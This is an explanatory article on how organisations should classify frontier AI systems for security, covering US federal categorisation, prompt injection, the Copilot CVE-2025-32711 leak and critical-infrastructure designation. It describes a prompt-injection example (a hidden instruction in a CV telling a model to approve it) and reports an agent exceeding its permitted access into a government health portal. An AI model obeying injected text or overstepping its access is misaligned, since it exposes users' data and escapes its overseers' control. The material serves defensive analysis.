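# Classifying frontier AI for security: ordinary software or sensitive infrastructure?

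## What is being classified, and what a classification does

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, together with the service, tools, stored data and computers through which it runs. OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies, are among the best-known developers. Security classification means assigning such a system to a risk class that determines how it is protected. This is separate from the government use of "classified" to mean officially secret, and a system can be in the highest risk class without holding any secret documents.

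The definition deliberately covers more than the model. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) uses a narrower definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which covered large models that exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. Read literally, that excludes every model already in use. It also excludes the systems around the model, where much of the security work happens.

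Organisations have to classify frontier AI in the course of routine office work. Suppose a ministry or a bank has begun to use a frontier model, and its security officer must enter it in the risk register, the list of the organisation's systems and what could go wrong with each. If the officer writes "business software", the model gets roughly the budget and controls of an expenses tool, and incidents may be reported only to the IT department. A more serious classification may bring vetted staff, outside testing and a duty to telephone a government agency when something goes wrong. Lawyers at Cravath, Swaine & Moore explain in Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) that the US still has no single federal law on how companies build and use AI, so American legislation does not settle the officer's choice.

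### The parts of the system

One register entry for "the AI" will probably be wrong, because the parts have different owners and fail in different ways. Seven are worth separating:

- Model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. Whoever holds the file and enough computing power can run the model, without the developer's permission or its safeguards.
- Training code and research ideas, from which a developer makes the next model. Some of this never sits in a file, and an engineer can carry it out in memory.
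- The hosted service: the logins, filters and other software through which customers send requests and receive answers.
- Stored conversations, including any documents that users upload.
- Connected tools and data, such as the mailboxes, code stores and databases that a customer lets the model read or operate.
- Staff with access to any of the above, at the developer and at its contractors.
- Data centres, with their chips, power supply and cooling.

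The bank's security officer controls the connected tools, has some say over how long the developer keeps conversations, and normally has no access to the weights. The bank depends on the weights and the data centre, but they are someone else's assets. A bank that downloads a model with openly published weights and runs it on its own machines lists the computers and the hosted service among its own assets.

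US federal standards already count personnel among the "information resources" that make up a system, and recent criminal cases give further reason to include staff and ideas. According to Mint's *AI national security threat*, police arrested an OpenAI engineer in early October 2026. Prosecutors accuse the engineer of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, an allegation no court has yet tested. In January a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. As Mint describes them, neither case centered on a copy of a model. Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, told Fox News Digital that an outsider can learn a good deal just from what a company is working on and who its partners are.

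### The vocabulary of risk

A risk assessment starts from an asset, meaning anything whose loss or misuse would cause harm. The glossary of *Special Publication 800-60 Volume II*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives standard definitions of the other terms. A threat is a circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat could exploit or trigger. Impact is the size of the resulting harm, and risk combines impact with the likelihood that the threat occurs. A control is a technical, physical or organisational measure that lowers the risk.

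In a payroll system, for example, the assets are the salary records and the ability to pay people on time. One threat is a criminal who wants to redirect salaries to his own account, and a login that needs only a password is a vulnerability he could use. The officer estimates how likely such an attempt is to succeed and how much it would cost. Controls can change either part of that estimate. A second login step makes the theft less likely, while a daily limit on transfers reduces the loss without changing the likelihood.

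Estimates of likelihood are usually less reliable than estimates of impact, and for frontier AI they are very unreliable. An officer can estimate the rate of payroll fraud from its long history, but there is no comparable record of foreign states stealing frontier model weights, so an estimate of the yearly probability is mostly judgement. This is one argument for classifying systems by impact and leaving likelihood to a later step, as the US government does.

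### Low, moderate and high

The federal method is based on two short NIST standards, *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004) and *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 200, 2006).

FIPS 199 uses three security objectives, which come from statute. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the information. Integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys it. Availability means that people who need the information or the system can get at it in time. For each objective the agency asks how bad a failure would be:

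- Low: a limited adverse effect. The organisation still performs its primary functions, though noticeably less well.
- Moderate: a serious adverse effect. Performance drops significantly, or individuals suffer significant harm short of death or life-threatening injury.
- High: a severe or catastrophic adverse effect. The organisation cannot perform one or more of its primary functions, or people die or suffer life-threatening injuries.

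The agency lists the types of information in the system, rates each type on each objective, and takes the highest value in each column. FIPS 200 then reduces the three values to one by the same rule, which NIST calls the high-water mark:

overall level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

A single "high" rating therefore makes the whole system high-impact. For the payroll system, NIST supplies provisional ratings. An agency can adjust them, and may need to raise them where a compromise would affect critical infrastructure.

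| Information in the payroll system | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation management | Low | Low | Low |
| Payments | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Personal identity and authentication | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Highest in each column | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

The result is a moderate-impact system. If the agency moves the identity records to another system, the bottom row becomes low, moderate, low, but the overall level stays moderate because the payments data still need protection from tampering. The rule therefore gives the same level to two systems with different security needs. NIST justifies this by arguing that the objectives depend on one another, so a compromise of one usually affects the rest. That is plausible for payroll, where a thief who reads an administrator's password (confidentiality) can then alter bank details (integrity)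 and lock everyone out (availability).

The overall level determines the starting set of controls, which an agency then tailors. NIST publishes one such baseline for each level. Secureframe, a vendor of compliance software, counts 370 controls and enhancements in the high baseline, 287 in the moderate one and 149 in the low one. The controls cover much more than software. FIPS 200 names seventeen areas of security, including personnel, physical protection, contingency planning and incident response. Incident response includes a duty to report incidents to the appropriate officials or authorities. The class therefore determines budget, controls and notification, at least inside the federal government.

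A single overall rating can hide what kind of protection a system needs. NIST gives the example of a power plant whose control system distributes electricity to a military installation. Disclosure of the sensor readings would do no harm, but false or missing readings could be catastrophic, so the plant rates integrity and availability as high. (Its managers then raise confidentiality from low to moderate to reflect more realistically the harm a leak of system-level information could do.) A developer rating its model weights would plausibly reach nearly the opposite result. Disclosure could be catastrophic because the developer cannot recall a copied file, whereas losing one copy matters little if there are others. Both systems are rated "high" overall and start from the same baseline, although the plant's main need is to keep running and the developer's is to keep the weights secret. NIST's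 argument from dependence is also weaker for model weights, because copying them doesn't disrupt the developer's own service. It still has some force, since an intruder who could copy the weights might also have been able to alter them.

### National security systems

The US Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for military, intelligence and similar systems, keeps the three ratings separate instead of combining them into a single grade. Its instruction *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022) explains that separate ratings allow a more specific choice of controls and leave less to adjust afterwards. The committee's baselines also assume that insider threats exist in the organisation and that advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled and well-funded attackers who stay hidden for long periods, are targeting the system and may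 already be inside it. Those assumptions suit a frontier developer rather well, but the instruction applies only to systems that meet a legal definition.

Under the U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions* (2020), a national security system is an information system that an agency uses or operates, or that a contractor or other organisation uses or operates on its behalf, and that satisfies at least one of these conditions:

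- It has to do with intelligence work, with making or breaking codes for national security, with directing troops, or with equipment built into a weapon.
- It is critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions. Routine administrative and business systems do not count under this condition, and the statute names payroll as an example.
- Procedures for classified information protect it at all times.

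The payroll exclusion applies only to the middle condition. An army payroll system is normally an ordinary federal system, even though soldiers depend on it, but it would still be a national security system if it ran permanently under the procedures for classified information. The label also affects oversight, since under the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*, only an entity that the agency head designates may carry out the part of the required security evaluation that concerns a national security system.

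The legal status of a frontier model therefore depends on its use. One copy of the weights could help an intelligence analyst in a national security system, while another helps a personnel office in an ordinary federal system. A third copy that serves a supermarket chain falls under neither regime, and neither does the developer's training cluster, unless the developer runs it on an agency's behalf. NIST encourages private owners of critical infrastructure to consider using its standards, but the standards do not oblige them to do so.

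### Harm that the three ratings miss

Separate ratings still describe a system by the information in it. NIST acknowledges in a footnote to FIPS 199 that running programs also need protection and could have their own category. It leaves them out for simplicity, assuming that the highest-impact information already represents the worst case. That assumption does little harm for payroll, but it fails for an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools) that reads only public web pages and is allowed to run code on the open internet. All the information in that system might rate low, but the running program could still do serious damage.

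The weights are information too, so an agency could try to fix the method by rating them as high. That would cover theft, but not a customer with a valid account who gets the model to help with an attack, because nobody has gained unauthorised access, altered a record or interrupted the service. Ee and colleagues made this distinction in 2023 by separating an attack's "effect on model" from its "effect on world". They noted that cybersecurity catalogues typically deal with attacks on AI models, and proposed extending them to attacks that people carry out with AI models.

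AI systems can also cause harm that no attacker intended. UA.News' *Sztuczna inteligencja staje się zagrożeniem dla bezpieczeństwa narodowego* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent on a research task exceeded its permitted access and got into an Australian government health statistics portal, where it opened non-public files. Government investigators found no breach of patients' personal data. OpenAI told the Australian authorities only in September. On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations, including mandatory reporting of dangerous AI behaviour.

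U.S. law did not govern that episode, but its definition of an incident shows why the duty to report was unclear. The U.S. Code counts an event as an incident if it unlawfully jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of a system, or if it violates law, security policies or acceptable-use policies. The Australian portal plainly suffered one. OpenAI's own systems, as far as the account goes, lost no confidentiality, integrity or availability, so only the wording about violations would cover the event on OpenAI's side. A company might conclude in good faith that it had nothing to report if it classified its model as software to be kept secure, but not if it classified the model as something dangerous that had escaped.

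### Six answers to one question

Disputes over the class are mostly disputes over which harm to ask about, and six answers are current.

The most familiar view is that a frontier AI system is software, and that the relevant harm comes from flaws in the product. *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), says that AI may differ from traditional software but the fundamental security practices still apply. These include "secure by design", under which makers build security into their products rather than leaving it to customers. The page predates the events of 2026 and still cites a 2023 executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

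Whether an AI system counts as critical infrastructure depends on what else stops working when it fails. US law reserves the term for systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on the nation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the government to designate the whole AI sector as critical infrastructure, and SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) lists models, data centres, specialised hardware and the organisations behind them among the things the group would include.

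Intelligence exposure occurs when information useful to a foreign intelligence service leaves its holder's control. This can happen even when the software works perfectly, for example because an official pasted the information into a chat window. The concern is therefore what passes through the system and who can read it. Supplier risk depends on who owns the company behind the product, which government can give it orders, and whether it could alter or withdraw the product. Governments asked these questions about telephone equipment long before they asked them about AI, and NIST added a separate family for supply-chain risk in the fifth revision of its main catalogue of controls.

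If the system is a theft target, the harm depends on what a thief would gain. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, argue that advanced AI has gone from commercial software to technology that people view as a strategic national asset. RAND, a US research institute, has a five-step scale for how strong an attacker a model's weights should be protected against. If the system is instead a hazard, it is graded by the harm its capabilities could enable, whoever is using it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that US agencies set hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards at each level, modeled on existing categories for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories.

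"Sensitive infrastructure" covers several of these and has no settled legal meaning. The phrase makes sense for systems whose compromise would harm many people besides their owners and users. A frontier system could qualify because hospitals depend on it, because it holds confidential information from a million officials, or because its stolen weights would give an enemy a weapon. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and someone who uses the phrase may mean only one of them.

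All six answers can be true of one system, since a system can have bugs, be indispensable, leak secrets, come from a doubtful supplier, attract spies and enable attacks. The officer could in principle write all six in the register, but the controls they call for can conflict. An operator has reason to delete conversations quickly to limit exposure, but also to keep them long enough to detect misuse and so reduce the hazard. Keeping copies of the weights in many data centres protects against outages, but each extra copy is another place they could be stolen from.

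## Frontier AI as ordinary software

A well-known argument supports classifying a frontier model as "business software". In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, written for CISA in 2023, Lai and Spring argue that AI is "a type of software system", despite the mysticism surrounding it. It processes data and uses statistical reasoning to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. Lai and Spring accept that this makes AI very powerful, but they don't think it puts AI in a different category. They want developers to start with the software industry's existing practices for design, testing, managing vulnerabilities, handling incidents and retiring old products, and to add to them where AI needs something more.

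The argument depends largely on how attackers behave. Specially prepared inputs can make image-recognition software misread a scene, so that a car drives incorrectly or a security camera misses an object. Lai and Spring point out that an attacker can also change the model's output by breaking into the underlying computer, using methods that attackers have practised for years. On this view, AI-specific weaknesses matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure. A bank that lets its administrators log in with only a password would probably do better to strengthen those logins before buying a product to screen prompts.

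Lai and Spring also worry about technical debt, which is work that a team postpones to ship sooner and must do later with more effort. They think AI developers have taken on too much of it by skipping standard security practice. They propose a fairly demanding form of "secure by design", in which the maker treats customers' security as a core business requirement from the first idea to the end of the product's life. The product must also be safe to use out of the box, with little or no configuration or extra cost.

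Spring and Bawa later made the corresponding argument about testing in *AI Red Teaming*, again for CISA. They define red teaming as a third-party safety and security evaluation, and treat it as one part of the testing regime that engineers have used on software for more than four decades. They argue that a parallel regime for AI would waste time and money. AI differs in some technical details, they write, but "none so large as to warrant a drastically different approach".

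CISA's general page on AI still takes this position. In October 2026, however, CISA, NIST and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices that fit it less neatly. The practices cover incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents, and they build on NIST's existing cybersecurity framework and incident guidance. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies distinguish a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target, from a "control incident", in which the AI system is the source because an agent has taken significant actions that nobody instructed. CISA therefore now seems to treat AI as software, while holding that organisations training or testing highly autonomous agents need a second kind of incident plan.

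### From inventory to verified patch

Security teams manage ordinary software through a repeating cycle. Spring and Bawa mention a flaw that shows it at work: CVE-2021-23017, found in 2021 in the popular web server NGINX, where a change to one or a few bytes of input could give an attacker total control of the machine. A bank that runs NGINX would deal with it roughly like this:

1. Inventory. The bank keeps a list of its computers and programs. Ideally it also has a software bill of materials for each program, which lists the components inside, so that it can find NGINX even where another company has built it into a product.
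2. Discovery. Someone finds the flaw and, if well-meaning, reports it privately to the maker.
3. Identification. The maker or another authorised body gives the flaw a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, so that everyone who discusses it means the same thing. A companion catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), sorts flaws by type.
4. Scoring. An analyst rates the flaw's severity from 0 to 10, and the bank uses the score to decide what to fix first.
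5. Patching. The maker releases a corrected version and the bank installs it.
6. Verification. The bank scans its network for machines that still run the old version, and may try the known attack on the new one.

Lai and Spring want AI products to go through the same cycle. Flaws would get CVE numbers, and bills of materials would list models and everything they depend on, including data.

The US government has relied more on this cycle in 2026, partly because AI is speeding up attacks on all software. In June, Federal News Network reported that Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, planned binding directives to federal agencies on how they find and repair vulnerabilities. The executive order of 2 June also required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate on new software flaws and decide which to patch first. Even if AI fits this cycle perfectly, running it takes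 staff, and CISA's had fallen from roughly 3,400 to 2,200. The Secretary of Homeland Security told Congress that the agency needed 2,800.

Much of the cycle fits frontier AI. The hosted service, connected tools and data centre of a frontier system consist mostly of ordinary computers running ordinary programs, and an unpatched server is as dangerous there as anywhere else. Access control also carries over, with one adjustment. Attackers can sometimes extract training data from a model, so Lai and Spring reason that even an organisation that isn't especially risk-averse would restrict access to the model as tightly as access to the data.

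Dependency checks may matter more for AI than for older software. Some model file formats can carry executable code, so a bank that downloads an openly published model should treat the file as a program from an unknown source. Lai and Spring want the systems that open such files to block untrusted code and to be written in memory-safe languages, which prevent a large class of programming errors. Logging also applies to AI, but it has to record new things, such as the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls.

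These practices are uncontroversial, and an organisation that followed all of them would be better protected than most. But prompt injection casts doubt on the four assumptions behind the cycle: that someone can locate a flaw, that a patch removes it, that a system can keep instructions apart from data, and that its makers can specify its behaviour in advance.

### Instructions and data

A prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads, which the model then follows as if it were an instruction. The term dates from 2022. For example, a recruiter's software might use a model to score each CV against the job requirements, and an applicant might hide a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve it. If the model complies, the applicant has given instructions to a system he has no access to.

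Many security professionals recognise this as an old problem, similar to SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, such as the surname box. A carelessly written site pastes the text into its query, and the database executes it. In both cases, the system treats what should be data as an instruction.

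David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that comparing the two is dangerous. SQL injection has a real fix, the parameterised query. The program sends the database a fixed command and passes the user's text separately as a value. The database then treats that text as a value even if it contains commands.

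A language model has no equivalent of the separate value. It receives a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next one. The developer's instructions, the user's question and a stranger's CV all arrive in that sequence. Developers can label the CV as data, train the model to prioritise the real instructions, or run a detector over the input. These measures help, but according to David C, each tries to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that does not make one. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

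David C prefers to describe the model as a "confused deputy", a privileged component that someone without its privileges can trick into acting for them. Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that the trick will sometimes work. If a model can call tools, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that the task may not be a good use for a language model.

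David C explains a mechanism but gives no failure rates for particular defences. His argument also concerns current language models, so it would not apply to a future design that genuinely separates instructions from data. He points to research at Google and ETH Zurich on designing the surrounding application so that a successful injection achieves less. Relying on that research means accepting his main point, that the protection has to sit outside the model.

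His advice partly supports the software view, because the safeguards he trusts most are deterministic, meaning that conventional code limits what the system can do regardless of what the model outputs. For example, a rule that blocks payments above a certain amount is ordinary software, and a security team can test it as such.

### Flaws without an address

A programmer who fixes a bug in NGINX can point to the lines of code that caused it, but nobody can do this with a model's weights. If a model follows an instruction hidden in a CV, the cause lies somewhere in a very large file of learned numbers, and the same numbers produce the behaviour that customers pay for.

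*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary NIST draft (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), accepts that this is at least a difference of degree. According to the draft, AI vulnerabilities are harder to predict, identify, verify, diagnose and document than those of other computer systems, and some are inherent to the model or its training data. That matters for the third step of the cycle, because a CVE entry needs a describable flaw in an identifiable product, and nearly every product of this kind sometimes follows instructions in documents.

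Spring and Bawa fairly reply that flaws in older software were also hard to find. In 1986, software errors in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. The cause was a race condition, an error that appears only when operations run in the wrong order. Race conditions are often hard to reproduce, and engineers can struggle to find which line to change. But the reply doesn't fully apply to model weights, because even a race condition can be traced to some line, or set of lines, that a programmer can eventually correct.

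Patching a model differs from patching ordinary software for the same reason. A developer who learns of a successful prompt injection can retrain the model on examples of it or add a filter. David C warns particularly against filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. After retraining, the model may resist the reported injection and many similar ones, but the developer can only estimate how many.

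Verification then becomes a matter of statistics. Suppose a developer runs 300 test injections against a retrained model and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no success in 300 independent tests would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the developer can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. For many products that would be an excellent result. An attacker who makes 300 attempts against a true rate of 1 per cent, however, has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The real position could be better or worse than this, because attempts are not independent. An attacker learns from each failure, while the developer's tests may resemble one another more than they resemble what the attacker will think of. On the other side, a defender who logs failed tool calls may notice the attacker at the twentieth attempt, which is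 one reason why David C puts monitoring among his main recommendations.

By contrast, the bank that patches NGINX can send the known malicious bytes to the new version and see whether they still work. This test shows whether that flaw is fixed, though NGINX may still have others.

### Saying in advance what the system should do

To call something a flaw, a tester needs to know what correct behaviour is. The surname box has an exact rule, that the database must never execute what a visitor types, but such a rule is much harder to write for an AI office assistant. "Please forward this to accounts" may be a normal request in a colleague's email and an attack in a stranger's. A user who asks the assistant to "deal with my inbox" probably wants it to follow some instructions in the emails and ignore others, without having decided which.

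Spring and Bawa deny that this sets AI apart, and they give two kinds of evidence, one of them practical. The designers of automatic braking systems cannot list every pedestrian and patch of ice, so they model the likely conditions, add a safety margin in proportion to the harm, and test whether the real system matches the design assumptions. This good parallel suggests that testing can be useful even when the specification is loose. But an assistant with access to email, files and a web browser can take far more actions than a braking system, which has only one job, and the harm depends on the meaning of what the assistant reads.

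Their other evidence is theoretical and weaker. They cite Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, to argue that nobody can prove non-trivial properties of programs in general ahead of time. The theorem shows that no single procedure can decide such a property correctly for every possible program, but a careful programmer can still prove things about a particular program written with proof in mind. For example, a developer who uses parameterised queries throughout can rule out one type of attack without analysing every possible program.

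The October practices from CISA and its partners similarly distinguish cybersecurity problems from agents departing from their task on their own. The agencies count an action as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. An agent that obeys an injected command has followed instructions under this definition, so the agencies do not treat the injection as the primary cause of a control incident. Prompt injection therefore remains a cybersecurity problem, as the software view would classify it.

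### A leak with a number and a fix

In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that works with an organisation's emails and documents. An outsider could make the assistant disclose private data by giving it text to read, without any action by the user. The flaw was assigned the identifier CVE-2025-32711. According to the security company Field Effect, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, customers did not need to do anything, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

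This case strongly supports the software view. Outside researchers found the flaw and reported it to the maker, which fixed it before the details became public in June. The CVE catalogue was able to list an AI flaw without new procedures.

The scoring is less tidy. Spain's national cybersecurity institute lists the flaw in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) with a score of 9.3, which is "critical". Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711*, a security company's copy of the record, has 7.5, which is only "high". Version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System produces the lower figure like this:

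exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.9

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)(1 − 0)(1 − 0)] ≈ 3.6

score = 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5

The four decimals in the first line stand for an attack that works over the network, is not complex, and needs no account or user action. In the second line, 0.56 is the weight for a high loss of confidentiality, and the zeros mean no loss of integrity or availability. The score would be 9.3 if the scorer also judged that the attack reaches beyond the flawed component's security boundary and allows slight tampering. Analysts disagree about such judgements for ordinary software too, but the boundary is especially unclear for an assistant connected to a whole organisation's files.

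Neither score reflects how likely the same kind of flaw is to recur, because the formula rates one flaw at a time. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, described the Copilot flaw as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen other products. He expects the problem wherever a system combines access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted people and some way of sending data out. An assistant that reads a company's files and incoming mail has the first two by design. Microsoft could block one route for sending data out, but removing the other two conditions would remove most of the reason to buy the product.

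The catalogues also classified the flaw as a form of injection, the analogy that David C rejects. INCIBE's entry lists it as command injection (CWE-77), and Intruder's copy lists it under the broader category of injection (CWE-74). The standard remedy for both is to neutralise the special characters that a program might mistake for commands, but ordinary English has no such characters. On David C's account, the confused deputy category (CWE-441) would have been a better guide to what to do next.

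For the customer, the case barely resembles the cycle. A bank's inventory might list "Microsoft 365 Copilot", but INCIBE's entry specifies no affected versions, and Intruder's copy is tagged as covering a service that exists only on the maker's servers. The bank could not install, postpone or inspect the patch, and it had no old version to scan for, so it had to rely on Microsoft's word that the flaw was fixed. This is true of cloud software in general and has little to do with AI, but companies mostly sell access to frontier models as a hosted service, so it will be the normal situation for the officer who keeps the register. The officer does control which files and mailboxes the assistant can reach, and that decision was as important after the fix as before it.

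### NIST's extensions

If AI is software with some peculiarities, the natural policy is to keep the existing catalogues of security controls and annotate them for AI. NIST has been trying to do this in two projects, both unfinished in late 2026.

The more detailed one is a set of overlays for Special Publication 800-53, NIST's main catalogue of controls. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system by selecting controls, setting their parameters and adding guidance. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for a workshop in January 2026. In the outline, NIST (2026) planned an overview and four volumes of overlays, first for predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify), then for generative AI, AI developers and agents. It meant to publish the first drafts for comment by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in June, and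 to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

As of early December 2026, the newest document on the project's page is still the January outline. The page is now called NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, because an executive order of 29 September required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The new name does not reflect a change in the technology the overlays cover.

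The outline gives the software view some support. It covers eleven sample controls, including least privilege (giving each user and program only the access it needs), vulnerability scanning and preventing data theft. NIST proposes to add explanatory discussion to all eleven and to adjust a parameter in the one on vulnerability scanning, but it does not mark any of the requirements themselves for rewriting. If that pattern held for the whole series, it would be decent evidence that the existing controls need explanation more than replacement.

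There are reasons to doubt that it will hold. The samples come from the overlay for predictive AI, the easiest case, while the volumes on developers and agents come last. Another candidate control, as written in the main catalogue, requires a system to behave in a predictable and documented way when it receives invalid input. An engineer can meet that requirement for a form that expects a date, but it isn't clear what would count as invalid input for a language model, which accepts any text.

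The outline also assumes that the AI system is moderate-impact under FIPS 199 and that the organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline. NIST says it will revisit this. The assumption is reasonable for a bank's recruitment tool, but a developer whose weights rate "high" for confidentiality would start from the wrong baseline.

The second project, the Cyber AI Profile, is more general. It applies NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework, a list of outcomes that organisations use to plan their security, to securing AI systems, using AI in defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Megas and colleagues assume that the organisation already has a security programme and set out what AI adds to it, much as Lai and Spring recommended. They don't intend the profile to replace existing frameworks.

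NIST counted more than 1,400 comments on the December 2025 draft from the January workshop and the consultation. Its workshop report lists governance, AI attack surfaces and the stability of the Profile over time among the main themes. Three online sessions followed in April and May 2026, but in mid-November the project's renamed page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". An officer who wants official guidance on fitting a frontier model into existing controls therefore has a preliminary draft and an outline, neither of which is binding.

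NIST has gone further on incident response. In an internal report covered by MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency warns that response procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. Some of the more than 400 participants in the workshop behind the report warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. NIST plans to revise its core guidance and is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The second part would cover systems that are technically secure but cause harm anyway. It would still be an addition to the software guidance, but it would deal with events that the vulnerability cycle was not designed to handle.

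### Limiting the damage

Defenders of the software view can accept nearly everything above and still argue that prompt injection should be handled like earlier software flaws. Older software also had classes of flaw that nobody eliminated, they can argue, and engineers fixed the instances they found and designed systems so that a single failure did limited harm.

SQL injection is a poor precedent for this reply, though it seems the obvious one. According to David C, attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites had come to depend on SQL and few had protected themselves. A decade of breaches led to better defaults, and the flaw is now rare because the industry adopted a fix for its underlying cause. Prompt injection has no such fix at present, and David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their applications.

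Race conditions are a better precedent, because they have troubled programmers for decades and still have no general remedy. But a careful team can find and remove a race condition in a particular program, and no team can currently do the equivalent for a language model that reads text from strangers. Limits on damage therefore have to be the first line of defence for language models, whereas in older software they were mostly a backup to code that the team had tried to make correct.

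People may be an even closer precedent. Training cannot guarantee that a bank's clerks will never be deceived by a fraudster, so the bank caps the payments a clerk can make alone and requires a second signature above the cap. David C relays a similar rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to that party's level.

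A ministry might use an assistant to sort letters from the public. Under the rule, while the assistant reads a letter it can do only what the letter-writer could do. It can summarise the letter and propose a category, but it cannot search the ministry's files or send an email in an official's name. An injected command therefore achieves very little. However, most of the time savings would come from having the assistant compare the letter with the internal case file and send the reply, which the rule forbids. An official who wants this can have a person approve each step, accept the risk or give up the feature. Each option has drawbacks, and they grow with the amount of work the ministry wants to hand over.

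So the reply works for deployments that need only narrow permissions, which probably include a large share of what banks and ministries do with these models today. The officer can justifiably list such a deployment as software, provided the entry records what the model can access and assumes that someone will eventually trick it.

Treating frontier AI as ordinary software works less well where permissions do not limit the harm. Access limits do not help a developer after a thief has copied the weights, and an account holder may use a model to plan an attack without exceeding their permissions. Limits that each organisation sets for itself also do not address a weakness that thousands of them share. If a country's hospitals, banks and ministries all build on the same two or three models, one reliable prompt injection or one faulty update could affect all of them on the same day, however sensibly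 each had set its permissions.

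## Frontier AI as critical infrastructure

Some people want to classify frontier AI as critical infrastructure because many organisations depend on the same model. They worry less about flaws in the product than about how much of the country would suffer if the model stopped working. A bank can restrict what its own AI assistant can access, but it cannot control how many other organisations rely on the model behind it.

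### The legal test

Congress wrote the main US definition shortly after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, and it now stands at 42 U.S.C. 5195c(e). It has three elements:

- The thing at risk is a system or asset, "whether physical or virtual". Software and online services can therefore qualify alongside dams and power stations.
- The event is the "incapacity or destruction" of that system or asset.
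- The result is a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, public health or safety, or some combination of them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) calls this definition "asset-centric and consequence oriented". Officials who apply it look for particular assets whose loss would do great harm, then try to protect them.

The statute does not define "debilitating". For a separate list of priority assets, the Department of Homeland Security has used thresholds for four consequences: deaths, economic loss, the length of a mass evacuation and damage to national security. Losing a language model would be very unlikely to cause a mass evacuation. The case for classifying frontier AI as critical infrastructure therefore has to rest mainly on economic loss and national security, or on indirect deaths, for example if a hospital depends on the model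 to operate.

### Sixteen sectors and what membership brings

The president groups critical infrastructure into sectors and gives each one a lead agency, officially called a "sector risk management agency". National Security Memorandum 22, which President Biden issued in April 2024, lists 16 sectors.

| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| CISA, for the Department of Homeland Security | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
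| Department of War (formerly Defense) | Defense industrial base |
| Department of Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Health and Human Services | Healthcare and public health |
| Agriculture, with Health and Human Services | Food and agriculture |
| Homeland Security, with the General Services Administration | Government services and facilities |
| Homeland Security, with Transportation | Transportation systems |
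| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater |

Belonging to a designated critical infrastructure sector mostly brings help. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, lists incident response, cybersecurity software, access to a federal monitoring programme and tailored threat intelligence, often free of charge. Understaffed agencies also tend to look after designated sectors first.

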